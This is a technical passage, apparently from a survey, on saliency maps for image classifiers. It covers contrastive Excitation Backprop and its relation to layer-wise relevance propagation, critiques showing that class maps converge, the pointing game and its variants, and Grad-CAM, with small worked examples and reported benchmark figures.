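In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also covers the zebra. To separate the animals, Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary dual unit for each output, with the sign of every input weight reversed, so that the dual of "elephant" stands for "not elephant". Subtracting the dual's map from the plain one removes the units that both maps share and leaves those that favour "elephant".

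Doubling a signal at the top doubles it everywhere below, and adding two signals adds their maps. This linearity allows the program to subtract at the top rather than at the end:

$$C - \bar{C} = P_0 \cdot (P_1 - \bar{P}_1) \cdot P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

$P_0$ is the starting signal. $P_1$ holds the step probabilities out of the output layer, $\bar{P}_1$ holds those for the dual units, and the remaining matrices belong to the lower layers, which both output units share. The program takes one step down from each of the two output units, subtracts one result from the other, and sends the difference down in one further pass. It then sets negative values to zero. Because the two maps have the same total, some positive values remain unless the maps are identical.

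In the three-pixel network, the dual of "cat" has its positive connection to $h_2$, so its map is $(0, 0.33, 0.67)$. Subtracting this from the map for "cat" gives $(0.8, -0.13, -0.67)$, and setting negative values to zero leaves $(0.8, 0, 0)$. Pixel 2 no longer counts as evidence for "cat", which agrees with its gradient of zero.

However, the subtraction doesn't compare the strength of the evidence for a class with that for its dual, because both start with a probability of 1. In the variant of the network with a "cat" score of −11, the contrastive map is still $(0.8, 0, 0)$, so a reader needs to see the score beside the map.

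The same trick doesn't work with gradient magnitudes. Reversing the signs of the output weights turns the gradient $(2, 0, -3)$ into $(-2, 0, 3)$, which has the same absolute values, so the difference is zero everywhere. The trick does work with DeconvNet, which discards negative signals on the way down and so sends different signals for the two units, but it requires two full backward passes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method with the pointing game on a difficult subset of PASCAL VOC 2007, in which objects of the chosen class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. With GoogleNet, another ImageNet classifier, the full contrastive method was 72.3% accurate. When they left out $Z_i$ and only rescaled the two finished maps before subtracting, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Without any normalisation it was 41.6%, slightly worse than always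 pointing at the centre of the image. The plain map was 60.4% accurate, so contrast helped only when combined with normalisation at every layer.

The small network shows one way unnormalised subtraction goes wrong. Without $Z_i$, the map for "cat" is $(16, 4, 0)$ and the dual map is $(0, 3, 6)$. Subtraction leaves pixel 2 with a positive value because the numbers along the route through $h_1$ happen to be larger.

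These accuracies measure agreement with human boxes, but the ranking reverses on another task that uses boxes. When Zhang and colleagues used each kind of map to draw a box around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 38.7% for the plain map and 57.0% for the contrastive one. The contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object, so it can point to the object but produces a box that is too small.

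They also trained a network to predict about 18,000 tags from 6 million stock photographs, and its map for "father" in a family picture fell mostly on the child. They concluded that the network associates the tag with the presence of a child. This is plausible, since a man alone in a photograph seldom gets the tag "father", but the map is their only evidence for it. Editing the child out of the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag, would be a better test.

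### Video

In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a video frame by frame and carry information forward in time. The standard recurrent unit uses the tanh function, which can return negative values, so they replaced it with ReLU and found that the networks performed about equally well. The signal runs back through the time steps and then down the convolutional network for each frame. They normalised the signal over all frames together, so that a frame's total shows how much it contributed. To test the timing, they inserted a clip of one action into a video of another and used the maps to find it. For actions 65 frames long, with the length given, mean average precision was 73.5% for the contrastive maps, 56.3% for the plain maps and 47.7% for thresholding the network's predicted probabilities.

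The plain maps scored higher on spatial localisation. On about 3,200 videos with boxes around the people performing the actions, the peak fell inside the box in 61.5% of frames with the plain method and 39.1% with the contrastive one. The contrastive map marked the waves for "surfing" and the hoop for "basketball dunk". Bargal and colleagues explain that a standing person appears in many of the classes and does little to distinguish them. If so, the contrastive map better explains why the classifier chose surfing over another action, and it loses points for marking context that the classifier may well have used.

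### The same rule in layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues published a year before Excitation Backprop, is a closely related method. It starts with the class score instead of a probability and divides it among the units below:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\hat{a}_j w_{ji}}{\sum_k \hat{a}_k w_{ki}}\,R_i$$

This basic form also includes negative contributions. The three-pixel network's score of 1 splits into 4 at $h_1$ and −3 at $h_2$, and the map is $(4, 0, -3)$, the same as gradient times input. Such maps are noisy on photographs, so Bach and colleagues also proposed handling positive and negative contributions separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves only the positive contributions, which gives the Excitation Backprop rule. The two methods then differ only in the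 size of the starting signal, and rescaling the map for display usually removes that difference.

Deep Taylor Decomposition is one theoretical justification for the positive-only rule. It applies a Taylor expansion at each layer around a reference point, usually one where the unit's output is zero. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice of this point determines the result. If the point stays fixed while the layer's input changes slightly, the theory reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the point moves with the input, a suitable choice can justify any map. The expansion also requires the point and the input to lie in a region where the network is linear. In a small random network, none of the four rules they tried met this condition for every input. The positive-only rule might still work, but the theory gives little reason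 to expect it to.

### Why the signal loses track of the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) make a stronger objection in *When Explanations Lie*. Each layer multiplies the downward signal by a matrix without negative entries, and they prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every incoming signal into the same pattern, varying only in strength. Rescaling the map removes that variation, so the maps for all classes look alike.

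A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. We add three layers of two units each between the outputs and the hidden units of the three-pixel network, and every unit passes 60% of its signal to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. One class's signal starts entirely on the left, above $h_1$, and a second class's starts entirely on the right, above $h_2$. The first class's signal is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three, and the second class's split is the mirror image. The resulting pixel maps are $(0.403, 0.266, 0.331)$ for the first class and $(0.397, 0.267, 0.336)$ for the second. Without the extra layers they would be $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.33, 0.67)$.

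Sixt and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and multiplying by another non-negative matrix only mixes those columns, so the results stay inside the cone. Each further layer narrows the cone towards a single direction. Negative entries would let the signal leave the cone. The proof excludes some matrices, such as those with orthogonal columns. It also concerns infinitely long products, whereas real networks are finite, but in simulations with layers the size of those in VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

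Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks. They passed two random signals down from a high layer in place of the real one and compared the directions of the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match. With the positive-only rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network of six layers. On VGG-16, maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were almost identical. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" showed no visible difference. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because photographs in the usual benchmarks contain only one class of object.

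The theorem applies directly to plain Excitation Backprop, the positive-only version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Deep Taylor Decomposition. In the experiments, the popular setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged, although it allows some negative entries. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation also produce maps that depend little on the class, but for the different reason that Nie and colleagues found. The gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation don't have this particular problem. Neither does DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other on the way down. The objection also applies little to the first section's example of the water under the boats, because the Fisher vector classifier has no deep stack of layers.

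The contrastive version partly avoids this problem. Its subtraction puts negative values into the signal at the top, and Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class. But all the matrices below remain non-negative, and Sixt and colleagues expect that adding more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. In the example with three extra layers, subtracting the second map from the first leaves $(0.006, -0.001, -0.005)$. The peak is back on pixel 1, but the difference between the maps is less than a hundredth of its original size. With wider layers, the differences between classes can also settle into a fixed pattern of their own.

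VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, and contrast still raised its pointing accuracy on the difficult photographs from 55.1% to 66.8%, so three such layers are too few to undo the benefit. Convolutional layers also mix the signal more slowly, since each unit receives input from only a small neighbourhood, so a class signal that reaches the last convolutional layer can still determine which regions of the image are highlighted. Sixt and colleagues found this pattern on VGG-16 when they tested a mixed form of relevance propagation, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a version that favours positive contributions below. The class changed the brightness of whole regions but not the details inside them. A contrastive map should probably be read the same way, as evidence of roughly where the network found support for a class and not of which edges or textures it used there.

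### Replies

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) accept that such maps barely change when the upper layers are randomised, but they propose a different cause. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, they argue that any rule which filters out negative terms pulls the downward signal towards the pattern of responses in each layer, and so towards the image itself. This extends the result of Nie and colleagues from guided backpropagation to the positive-only rule. Removing weights should disrupt this process even though randomising them doesn't. When Zheng and colleagues set nearly all the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 to zero, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, the maps lost much of their content.

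They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they read as implying that no change in the top layers can alter the map. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Sixt and colleagues expected only partial convergence in convolutional layers, and their theorem excludes orthogonal and empty columns, which such drastic pruning is likely to produce. Both accounts could be true of the same network, and neither gives a reason to trust a plain map to distinguish classes.

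In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, argue that some of the similarity between maps is justified. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark whatever the upper layers do. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that the lake stayed irrelevant while the outline of a fish remained visible. This is a good reason to expect maps for different classes to overlap, but it doesn't explain identical maps, because a cat and a spaniel both excite the lower layers, and the upper layers determine which of them supports "Persian cat".

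In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) also consider similar maps unsurprising, because an ordinary classifier detects the same features for every class and weighs them differently only in its last layer. They therefore evaluate saliency methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, where the question determines which objects matter. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2022 version of the study found that the positive-only rule highlighted the right objects particularly well, and suggested that convergence may become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

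Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type, with an accuracy of 93.47%, and computed maps for 1,000 cases. The map didn't visibly change when they computed it for a wrong answer instead of the correct one, but it moved to other objects when they changed the question. They attribute this to where the question enters the network. Its encoding joins the image features right after the convolutional layers, and these layers learn together with it to respond to the objects the question is about. The answers separate only at the output. The maps matched the annotated objects, but they would have matched equally well whether computed for the answer "sphere" or "cube".

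## The pointing game: does the peak fall on the object?

Most of the accuracy figures for Excitation Backprop in the previous section come from the pointing game, a test that Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper to measure how well a saliency method can pick out one kind of object in a crowded scene. Later papers have also used the test to support a larger claim about how good an explanation is.

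The tester takes a photograph and a class that people have annotated in it, such as "dog". The saliency method makes a map for "dog", and the tester finds its peak. The result is a hit if the peak lies on any of the annotated dogs and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each class is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

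The tester supplies the correct class even if the classifier would have given a different answer, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare maps without also comparing the networks' accuracy. Since only the peak counts, the map doesn't have to cover the whole object, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold that separates marked pixels from the rest.

The researchers used the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) and 40,137 photographs from MS COCO, which has 80 classes and often several kinds of object in one picture. The VOC07 annotations are boxes, which include some background, while the COCO annotations follow each object's outline. They took classifiers trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer for the new classes.

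Three adjustments made the comparison fairer to methods with very coarse or very noisy maps:

- They enlarged every annotated region by a margin of 15 pixels. One of the competing methods, class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, produced maps only 7 cells across. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the peak can fall only at points about 32 pixels apart. With 15 extra pixels on each side, even an object 2 pixels wide spans one of these points.
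- They blurred the maps from the gradient, DeconvNet and layer-wise relevance propagation, since a single bright speck can otherwise decide the result. This improved the scores slightly.
- They read out the Excitation Backprop map at the layer that did best on separate images, which was the second pooling layer for GoogleNet.

Large objects make the game trivial, so Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on a difficult subset of each collection. As in the previous section, the images in this subset have small objects and at least one other class.

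### Pointing at the centre

These are the results for GoogleNet, in per cent:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| DeconvNet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
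| Excitation Backprop, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row gives the score for always pointing at the centre of the image, which requires no network or saliency method. This is right more than two thirds of the time on VOC07, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large. A score of 79.3% is only about a third of the way from the centre's score to a perfect one, and contrastive Excitation Backprop's score is about halfway. On CNN-S, a simpler network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly below the centre. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, also found the centre's accuracy surprisingly high on ImageNet.

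A method can therefore gain points by favouring the middle of the picture. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) give an example in *Ablation Path Saliency*. Their method gradually replaces a photograph with a blurred copy and looks for the parts that preserve the classification longest. Smoothing sometimes pushed the peak to the edge of the picture, so they added what they describe as a repair, a step that suppresses the map near the borders. On 100 photographs from VOC07, this raised the accuracy of one version from 52.4% to 76.4%, compared with 71.4% for always pointing at the centre. The researchers argue that the original peaks at the edge were errors, and they are probably right, but the step would also have raised the score if the network had really been using something near the edge.

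The difficult subset is more informative because it tests whether the map changes with the class. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog that don't overlap. A map that is the same for both classes has one peak, so it can score at most one hit out of two. To do better, a method needs information about which object belongs to which class, and without access to the annotations it can get this only from the network. On the difficult part of COCO, contrastive Excitation Backprop scored 48.3%, far above the 19.4% for the image centre, so its maps must contain a good deal of this information. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure roughly this, and the test measures it well.

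### Pointing and covering

The contrastive map is more accurate than the plain one at pointing but much less accurate at drawing boxes on ImageNet, where its error was 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain map and 41.6% for the gradient. Zhang and colleagues drew the tightest box around the pixels above a threshold, which was a multiple of the map's average value. They counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together) was at least 0.5.

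The threshold didn't cause this, because the researchers had tuned it separately for each method. For the contrastive map, the best multiple was zero, the lowest setting they tried, and its boxes were still usually too small.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) found a similar weakness on VGG-16. Boxes from contrastive Excitation Backprop had an error of 70.92%, compared with 61.12% for the gradient, when only the network's top prediction for each photograph was counted. On the same network, the contrastive map had done better than the gradient in the pointing game on VOC07, scoring 80.0% against 76.0%.

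Neither ranking shows which map is more faithful. If a network recognises elephants by their trunks, a map of the trunk alone is correct, and the box around it should be small. A plain map that covers the whole animal may better explain why the network chose "elephant", while the contrastive map explains why it chose "elephant" and not something else. Both tasks use the same kind of annotation, so a researcher who reports only one has chosen between these two kinds of explanation, perhaps without meaning to.

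### What a hit or a miss shows

In the three-pixel network's input, the object's box covers pixels 1 and 2, and pixel 3 is context. The gradient map, in absolute values, is $(2, 0, 3)$, which peaks at pixel 3, outside the box, and so counts as a miss. The Excitation Backprop map is $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, which is a hit because its peak is at pixel 1.

Both maps describe the network correctly. The gradient measures how much the score moves when a pixel changes, and it is largest at pixel 3, where a change of one unit moves the score by 3. Excitation Backprop measures how much each pixel contributed to the units that support "cat", and pixel 1 contributed the most. The second map scores higher in the pointing game because its peak falls inside the box a person drew around the cat, but nothing in the network's calculation makes that map better.

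The Excitation Backprop map is the same in the variant of this network with a "cat" score of −11, so it still scores a hit. The negative score doesn't affect the result because the tester supplied the class.

For a full-sized network, the tester usually doesn't know whether the map is faithful or whether the network relies on the object or on its context, and the meaning of a result depends on both.

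| | The network relies on the object | The network relies on context |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | A hit is correct. A miss suggests a map too coarse for the object or a poor annotation. | A miss is normal, and the map loses a point for being right. A hit can happen if the box or its margin includes the context. |
| Unfaithful map | A hit may be luck or a general tendency to mark objects. A miss correctly exposes a bad map. | A hit hides the network's reliance on context. A miss is deserved, but looks the same as a miss by a faithful map. |

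The pointing game tests faithfulness only when the classifier relies on the object itself (the left column). The classifier from the first section that recognised boats by the water belongs in the right column. Its most faithful map peaks on the water, so that map gets the worst score.

This also means that a higher score isn't always better. Suppose a network's strongest evidence lies on the object in 80% of photographs. A perfectly faithful method would score 80%, while a method that always marked the object would score 100%. An improvement up to 80% may mean that the maps are becoming more faithful, but any score above 80% must include hits where the map misplaces the network's strongest evidence. The pointing game doesn't measure the corresponding limit for GoogleNet, so the rise from 79.3% for the gradient to 85.1% for contrastive Excitation Backprop could be below or above it.

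Zhang and colleagues show two misses that they consider typical. Their map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and their map for "skis" on the ski poles. They explain that the objects in each pair often appear together, and say that the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the faucet. But if faucets usually come with sinks, a classifier trained only on image labels can improve its predictions by using faucets as evidence, so the map may correctly show what the classifier used. In the same paper, when the map for "father" fell on a child, the researchers took this as a discovery about what the network had learned. The peak on the faucet should be interpreted the same way. Someone could test this interpretation by editing the faucet out of the photograph and checking whether the score for "sink" falls, or by showing the network a faucet without a sink.

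Sagemüller and Verdier argue that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that the classifier uses information from an unexpected part of the image. They still defend the test as a rough check. If existing methods score highly, they reason, the classifier probably bases its decisions largely on localized features of real objects, and a useful new method should score about as well.

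Their results give this argument some support. On the difficult photographs among the first 1,000 in VOC07, Grad-CAM scored 80.4% with the ResNet-50 network, while always pointing at the centre scored 41.9%. A gap this large shows that the network contains information about where each class is, and it would be odd if that information did not affect the class score. The argument is weaker for any single photograph, and weaker still for small differences between methods. Sagemüller and Verdier's own method scored 64.8%. They suggest it might have scored lower because it is more sensitive to odd behaviour by the classifier, but the score would also be lower if the method were simply worse.

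### Scores that use more than the peak

The pointing game has several variants meant to make it less crude. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the game never tests what a method does with a class that isn't in the picture. They made maps for the network's five most probable classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. On a GoogleNet trained for COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive Excitation Backprop 60.30%.

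This version rewards a map for showing that a class has little support. Excitation Backprop is poorly suited to this because its starting signal is the same for every class. Correct rejections can also make up much of the score. In a photograph that contains two of the five predicted classes, blank maps for all five would earn three hits.

Other variants count the whole map. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, measure how much of the map's total lies on the object:

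$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, and $D$ is 1 on the outlined object and 0 elsewhere. They first widen the outline by about four pixels, because an object's edges may help identify it. In one of their examples, a map for "person" is a hit in the pointing game although only 14.7% of its total saliency is on people. In another, a map for "horse" just misses, although 64.6% of its total is on the horse.

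The two scores can rank methods quite differently. Raatikainen and Rahtu tested six methods on COCO with ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation came last in the pointing game, with 25.9%, but third in the Weighting Game, with 24.5%. Grad-CAM and a close variant of it led the Weighting Game, both with 30.5%. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, but it can still score well in the Weighting Game if that map happens to be brightest on objects.

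The energy-based pointing game uses almost the same formula, without widening the outline. Its weakness is that high scores are easy to get on large objects, since a completely uniform map has half its total on an object that fills half the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore divide the score by the object's share of the image to get a measure called lift. A uniform map has a lift of 1. In their photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, the objects fill 44.4% of the image on average, and the highest possible lift for an object of that size is about 2.25.

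Gu and Tresp instead keep only the strongest part of the map, up to a chosen percentage of its total, and count a hit if everything that remains lies inside the box. With a percentage close to zero, this is the original pointing game, and higher percentages make it stricter. Reporting results over the whole range avoids having to pick one percentage.

Researchers can also apply intersection over union directly to the map by comparing the annotated region with all pixels above a threshold, often half the maximum. The three-pixel network shows how much the choice of score matters. The last column is a map with the same value at every pixel, so it contains no information.

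| Score | Gradient, $(2, 0, 3)$ | Excitation Backprop, $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ | Even map, $(1, 1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit | depends on the rule for ties |
| Share of the total inside the box | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| Lift | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Intersection over union | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The even map scores best on intersection over union because the box covers most of this tiny image. The same thing happens in photographs. In the VOC 2012 experiment, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had the best pointing accuracy, 94.72%, and an intersection over union of only 26.10%. Grad-CAM++, another variant of Grad-CAM, pointed less accurately (88.22%) but had the best intersection over union, 42.75%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute this to spread-out maps, which overlap more with large boxes. For objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, their more concentrated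 maps had the best intersection over union as well.

All these variants use more of the map, and some correct for the object's size. But they all still compare the map with the object's location, so a faithful map of a faucet would do badly on every one.

### Layers, small objects and software

A method's score also depends on the layer from which the tester reads the map. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, compared layers on VOC07. The convolutional layers of ResNet-50 form four blocks, and the best one differed by method. It was the second for the gradient, the third for guided backpropagation, and the fourth for Grad-CAM and plain Excitation Backprop. For contrastive Excitation Backprop it was the third on the full test set and the fourth on the difficult subset. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM and both kinds of Excitation Backprop did best at the last convolutional layer,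 while guided backpropagation did best at the input. (The accompanying text states that the earliest layer was never the best, which doesn't fit this last entry in the table.)

Using the same layer for every method can therefore determine which one scores best. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient and DeconvNet produced no meaningful maps at GoogleNet's last convolutional block, because neither accounts for how strongly the units there responded. Contrastive Excitation Backprop does, and it lost only a little accuracy there. Choosing the best layer for each method seems fairer, but it means choosing the layer whose maps best match human annotations. Sagemüller and Verdier observe that several researchers seem to have tuned other settings this way too. They object that the best settings for pointing aren't necessarily the best for explaining the classifier, and that most applications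 have no annotations to tune with.

Deep layers have coarse grids, which limits how small an object the map can hit. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that smoothly enlarging a coarse map puts its peak at the centre of a cell, so even a good map can't hit a small object that lies between cell centres. An object needs to span at least two cells in each direction, or about four in total, to be sure of containing a centre.

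Many objects in their brain scans are below this size. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell on the deepest layer's 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM scored hits on 1.3% of these tumours. The researchers' own method reached 7.3% with the deepest layer alone and 27.7% when they added a layer with a 30 by 30 grid. Misses of this kind come from the grid, so they don't show whether the classifier relied on the tumour.

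The software that computes the score can also affect it. Sagemüller and Verdier used TorchRay, a library that includes the pointing game, and found that it assigns an accuracy of 0% to any class missing from the sample, as many are when the sample is small. Grad-CAM scored 57.1% on 1,000 COCO photographs but 48.9% on the first 100, and Sagemüller and Verdier attribute such drops mainly to this rule. A reader comparing pointing scores from two papers therefore needs to know the sample size, the layers, the margin and the network.

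### The test in 2026

Recent papers still use the pointing game, usually alongside tests that don't depend on annotations. A study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues shows why. LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the best pointing accuracy on the brain scans among the eight existing methods they tested, 30.73%. When they randomized the weights in the network's final classifying layer, the network could no longer classify anything, but the new LayerCAM maps still had a rank correlation of 0.920 with the old ones. A map that hardly changes when the classifier stops working can't contain much information about the classifier's decision, so the researchers treat LayerCAM's pointing score as weak evidence.

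Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, also compared saliency maps with maps made without using the network. They built a detector for fully AI-generated photographs in product reviews and tested whether saliency maps could show a moderator why the detector had rejected a picture. To compare the maps with annotations, they used 368 photographs that AI tools had edited in one region, and the pointing game was one of their scores. On another score, which treats every pixel as a separate decision, their own map was the best of the saliency methods but only matched a simple blob at the centre of the picture.

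The researchers also deleted the regions that each map marked and measured how far the detector's score fell. Their own map reliably beat a random one in this test, but the blob, a map of the edges in the photograph, and all the variants of Grad-CAM did not. The pixel-by-pixel score therefore couldn't distinguish a map that passed this test from one made without using the detector.

The annotations were part of the problem. Each marked the region that an editing tool was meant to change, but the tools sometimes changed pixels outside it. For one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. A detector might reasonably respond to any of these changes. Its evidence may also be a statistical pattern spread over the whole picture, which no single peak could represent.

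Some researchers use the position of the saliency to study the network rather than to judge the map. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained two copies of a network to recognise 200 species of bird. One had first learned to write captions, and the other had learned only to classify. They measured the share of each map that fell on the background, which is 1 minus the energy-based score. The network trained on captions had the lower share, and they concluded that it relied less on the background.

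This is a sensible use of annotations because it doesn't assume that the evidence should lie on the bird. But it requires a faithful map. One of their two saliency methods, attention rollout, combines the network's attention weights across layers without reference to any class. The researchers consider this acceptable because each photograph contains only one bird. Still, the regions that received attention may not have determined which species the network chose.

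## Grad-CAM: weighting the last feature maps by the class gradient

Grad-CAM, which did well in several of the pointing games above, traces the class score back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. It gives each feature map in that layer a weight for the chosen class and adds up the weighted maps. The idea comes from class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure.

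### Class activation mapping

In these networks, global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and replaces each feature map with the average of its values. One fully connected layer then computes every class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the grid, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Then

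$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second form swaps the order of the two sums, so the brackets contain one value per cell. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use these values as the saliency map and enlarge it to the size of the image. They set the layer's constant term to zero, which hardly affected accuracy, so the average of the map is the class score and each cell's value is exactly proportional to its contribution. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round top and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below.

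The drawback is that many networks don't end this way. To use the method on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to replace its fully connected layers with a convolutional layer, pooling and a single final layer, and retrain it. The network's first guess was then wrong for 33.4% of photographs, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. Another problem is that the map explains the rebuilt network, which may not be the one the user wanted to understand.

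GoogleNet already ended in pooling, but Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later layers to enlarge the final grid from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14. The new network classified slightly worse, yet its top-5 localisation error on ImageNet fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid.

### From final weights to averaged gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the same kind of map without rebuilding the network. They replaced the final weight with the average slope of the class score over the feature map:

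$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

A program runs the image through the network, backpropagates from the chosen score down to the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight, $\alpha^c_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative cells to zero and enlarges the result.

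If the network ends in global average pooling, the slope is $w^c_k/Z$ at every cell of map $k$, so the average slope $\alpha^c_k$ is also $w^c_k/Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$, which leaves the class activation map with its negative cells set to zero.

Two feature maps on a grid of 2 by 2 cells are enough for an example. Suppose their averaged gradients are 0.5 and −0.2:

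$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\-0.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The map marks the top left cell. The bottom row, where the second feature map lowers the class score, looks the same as the empty cell at the top right. Selvaraju and colleagues also show maps with the gradient's sign reversed, which here would give 0.2 and 0.4 in the bottom row. They interpret such a map as marking image regions whose removal would increase the network's confidence in the class.

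Removing the ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. Replacing each slope by its absolute value lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%, although this change discards whether a feature counts for or against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map for mixing up classes.

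With ten crops per image instead of one, Grad-CAM on the unaltered VGG-16 had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for class activation mapping on the rebuilt network. Its top-5 error was higher, at 46.41% against 45.14%. Grad-CAM's practical advantages are that it needs no retraining and works for any output with a gradient. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a captioning network, average saliency was 3.27 times as high inside the region a caption described as outside it, although the network had no training on regions.

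Selvaraju and colleagues also report an experiment that is harder to interpret. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, which they took as evidence of robustness. The probability of "boxer" had dropped from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but Grad-CAM is computed from the class score rather than the probability, and the score for "boxer" may have changed little while the score for "airliner" rose sharply. In that case, the maps could be faithful without showing why the network chose "airliner".

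### The link to contrastive Excitation Backprop

In the 2018 journal version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report a theoretical connection between contrastive Excitation Backprop and class activation maps. For a network with global average pooling, a short calculation brings the two together. Write the class activation map as $M^+ - M^-$, where $M^+$ collects the terms with positive weights and $M^-$ the sizes of the terms with negative ones. Plain Excitation Backprop, read at the last feature maps, divides a total of 1 in proportion to $M^+$. The dual unit, with its signs reversed, divides a total of 1 in proportion to $M^-$. The contrastive map, before the program removes negative values, is therefore

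$$\frac{M^+}{\sum M^+} - \frac{M^-}{\sum M^-}$$

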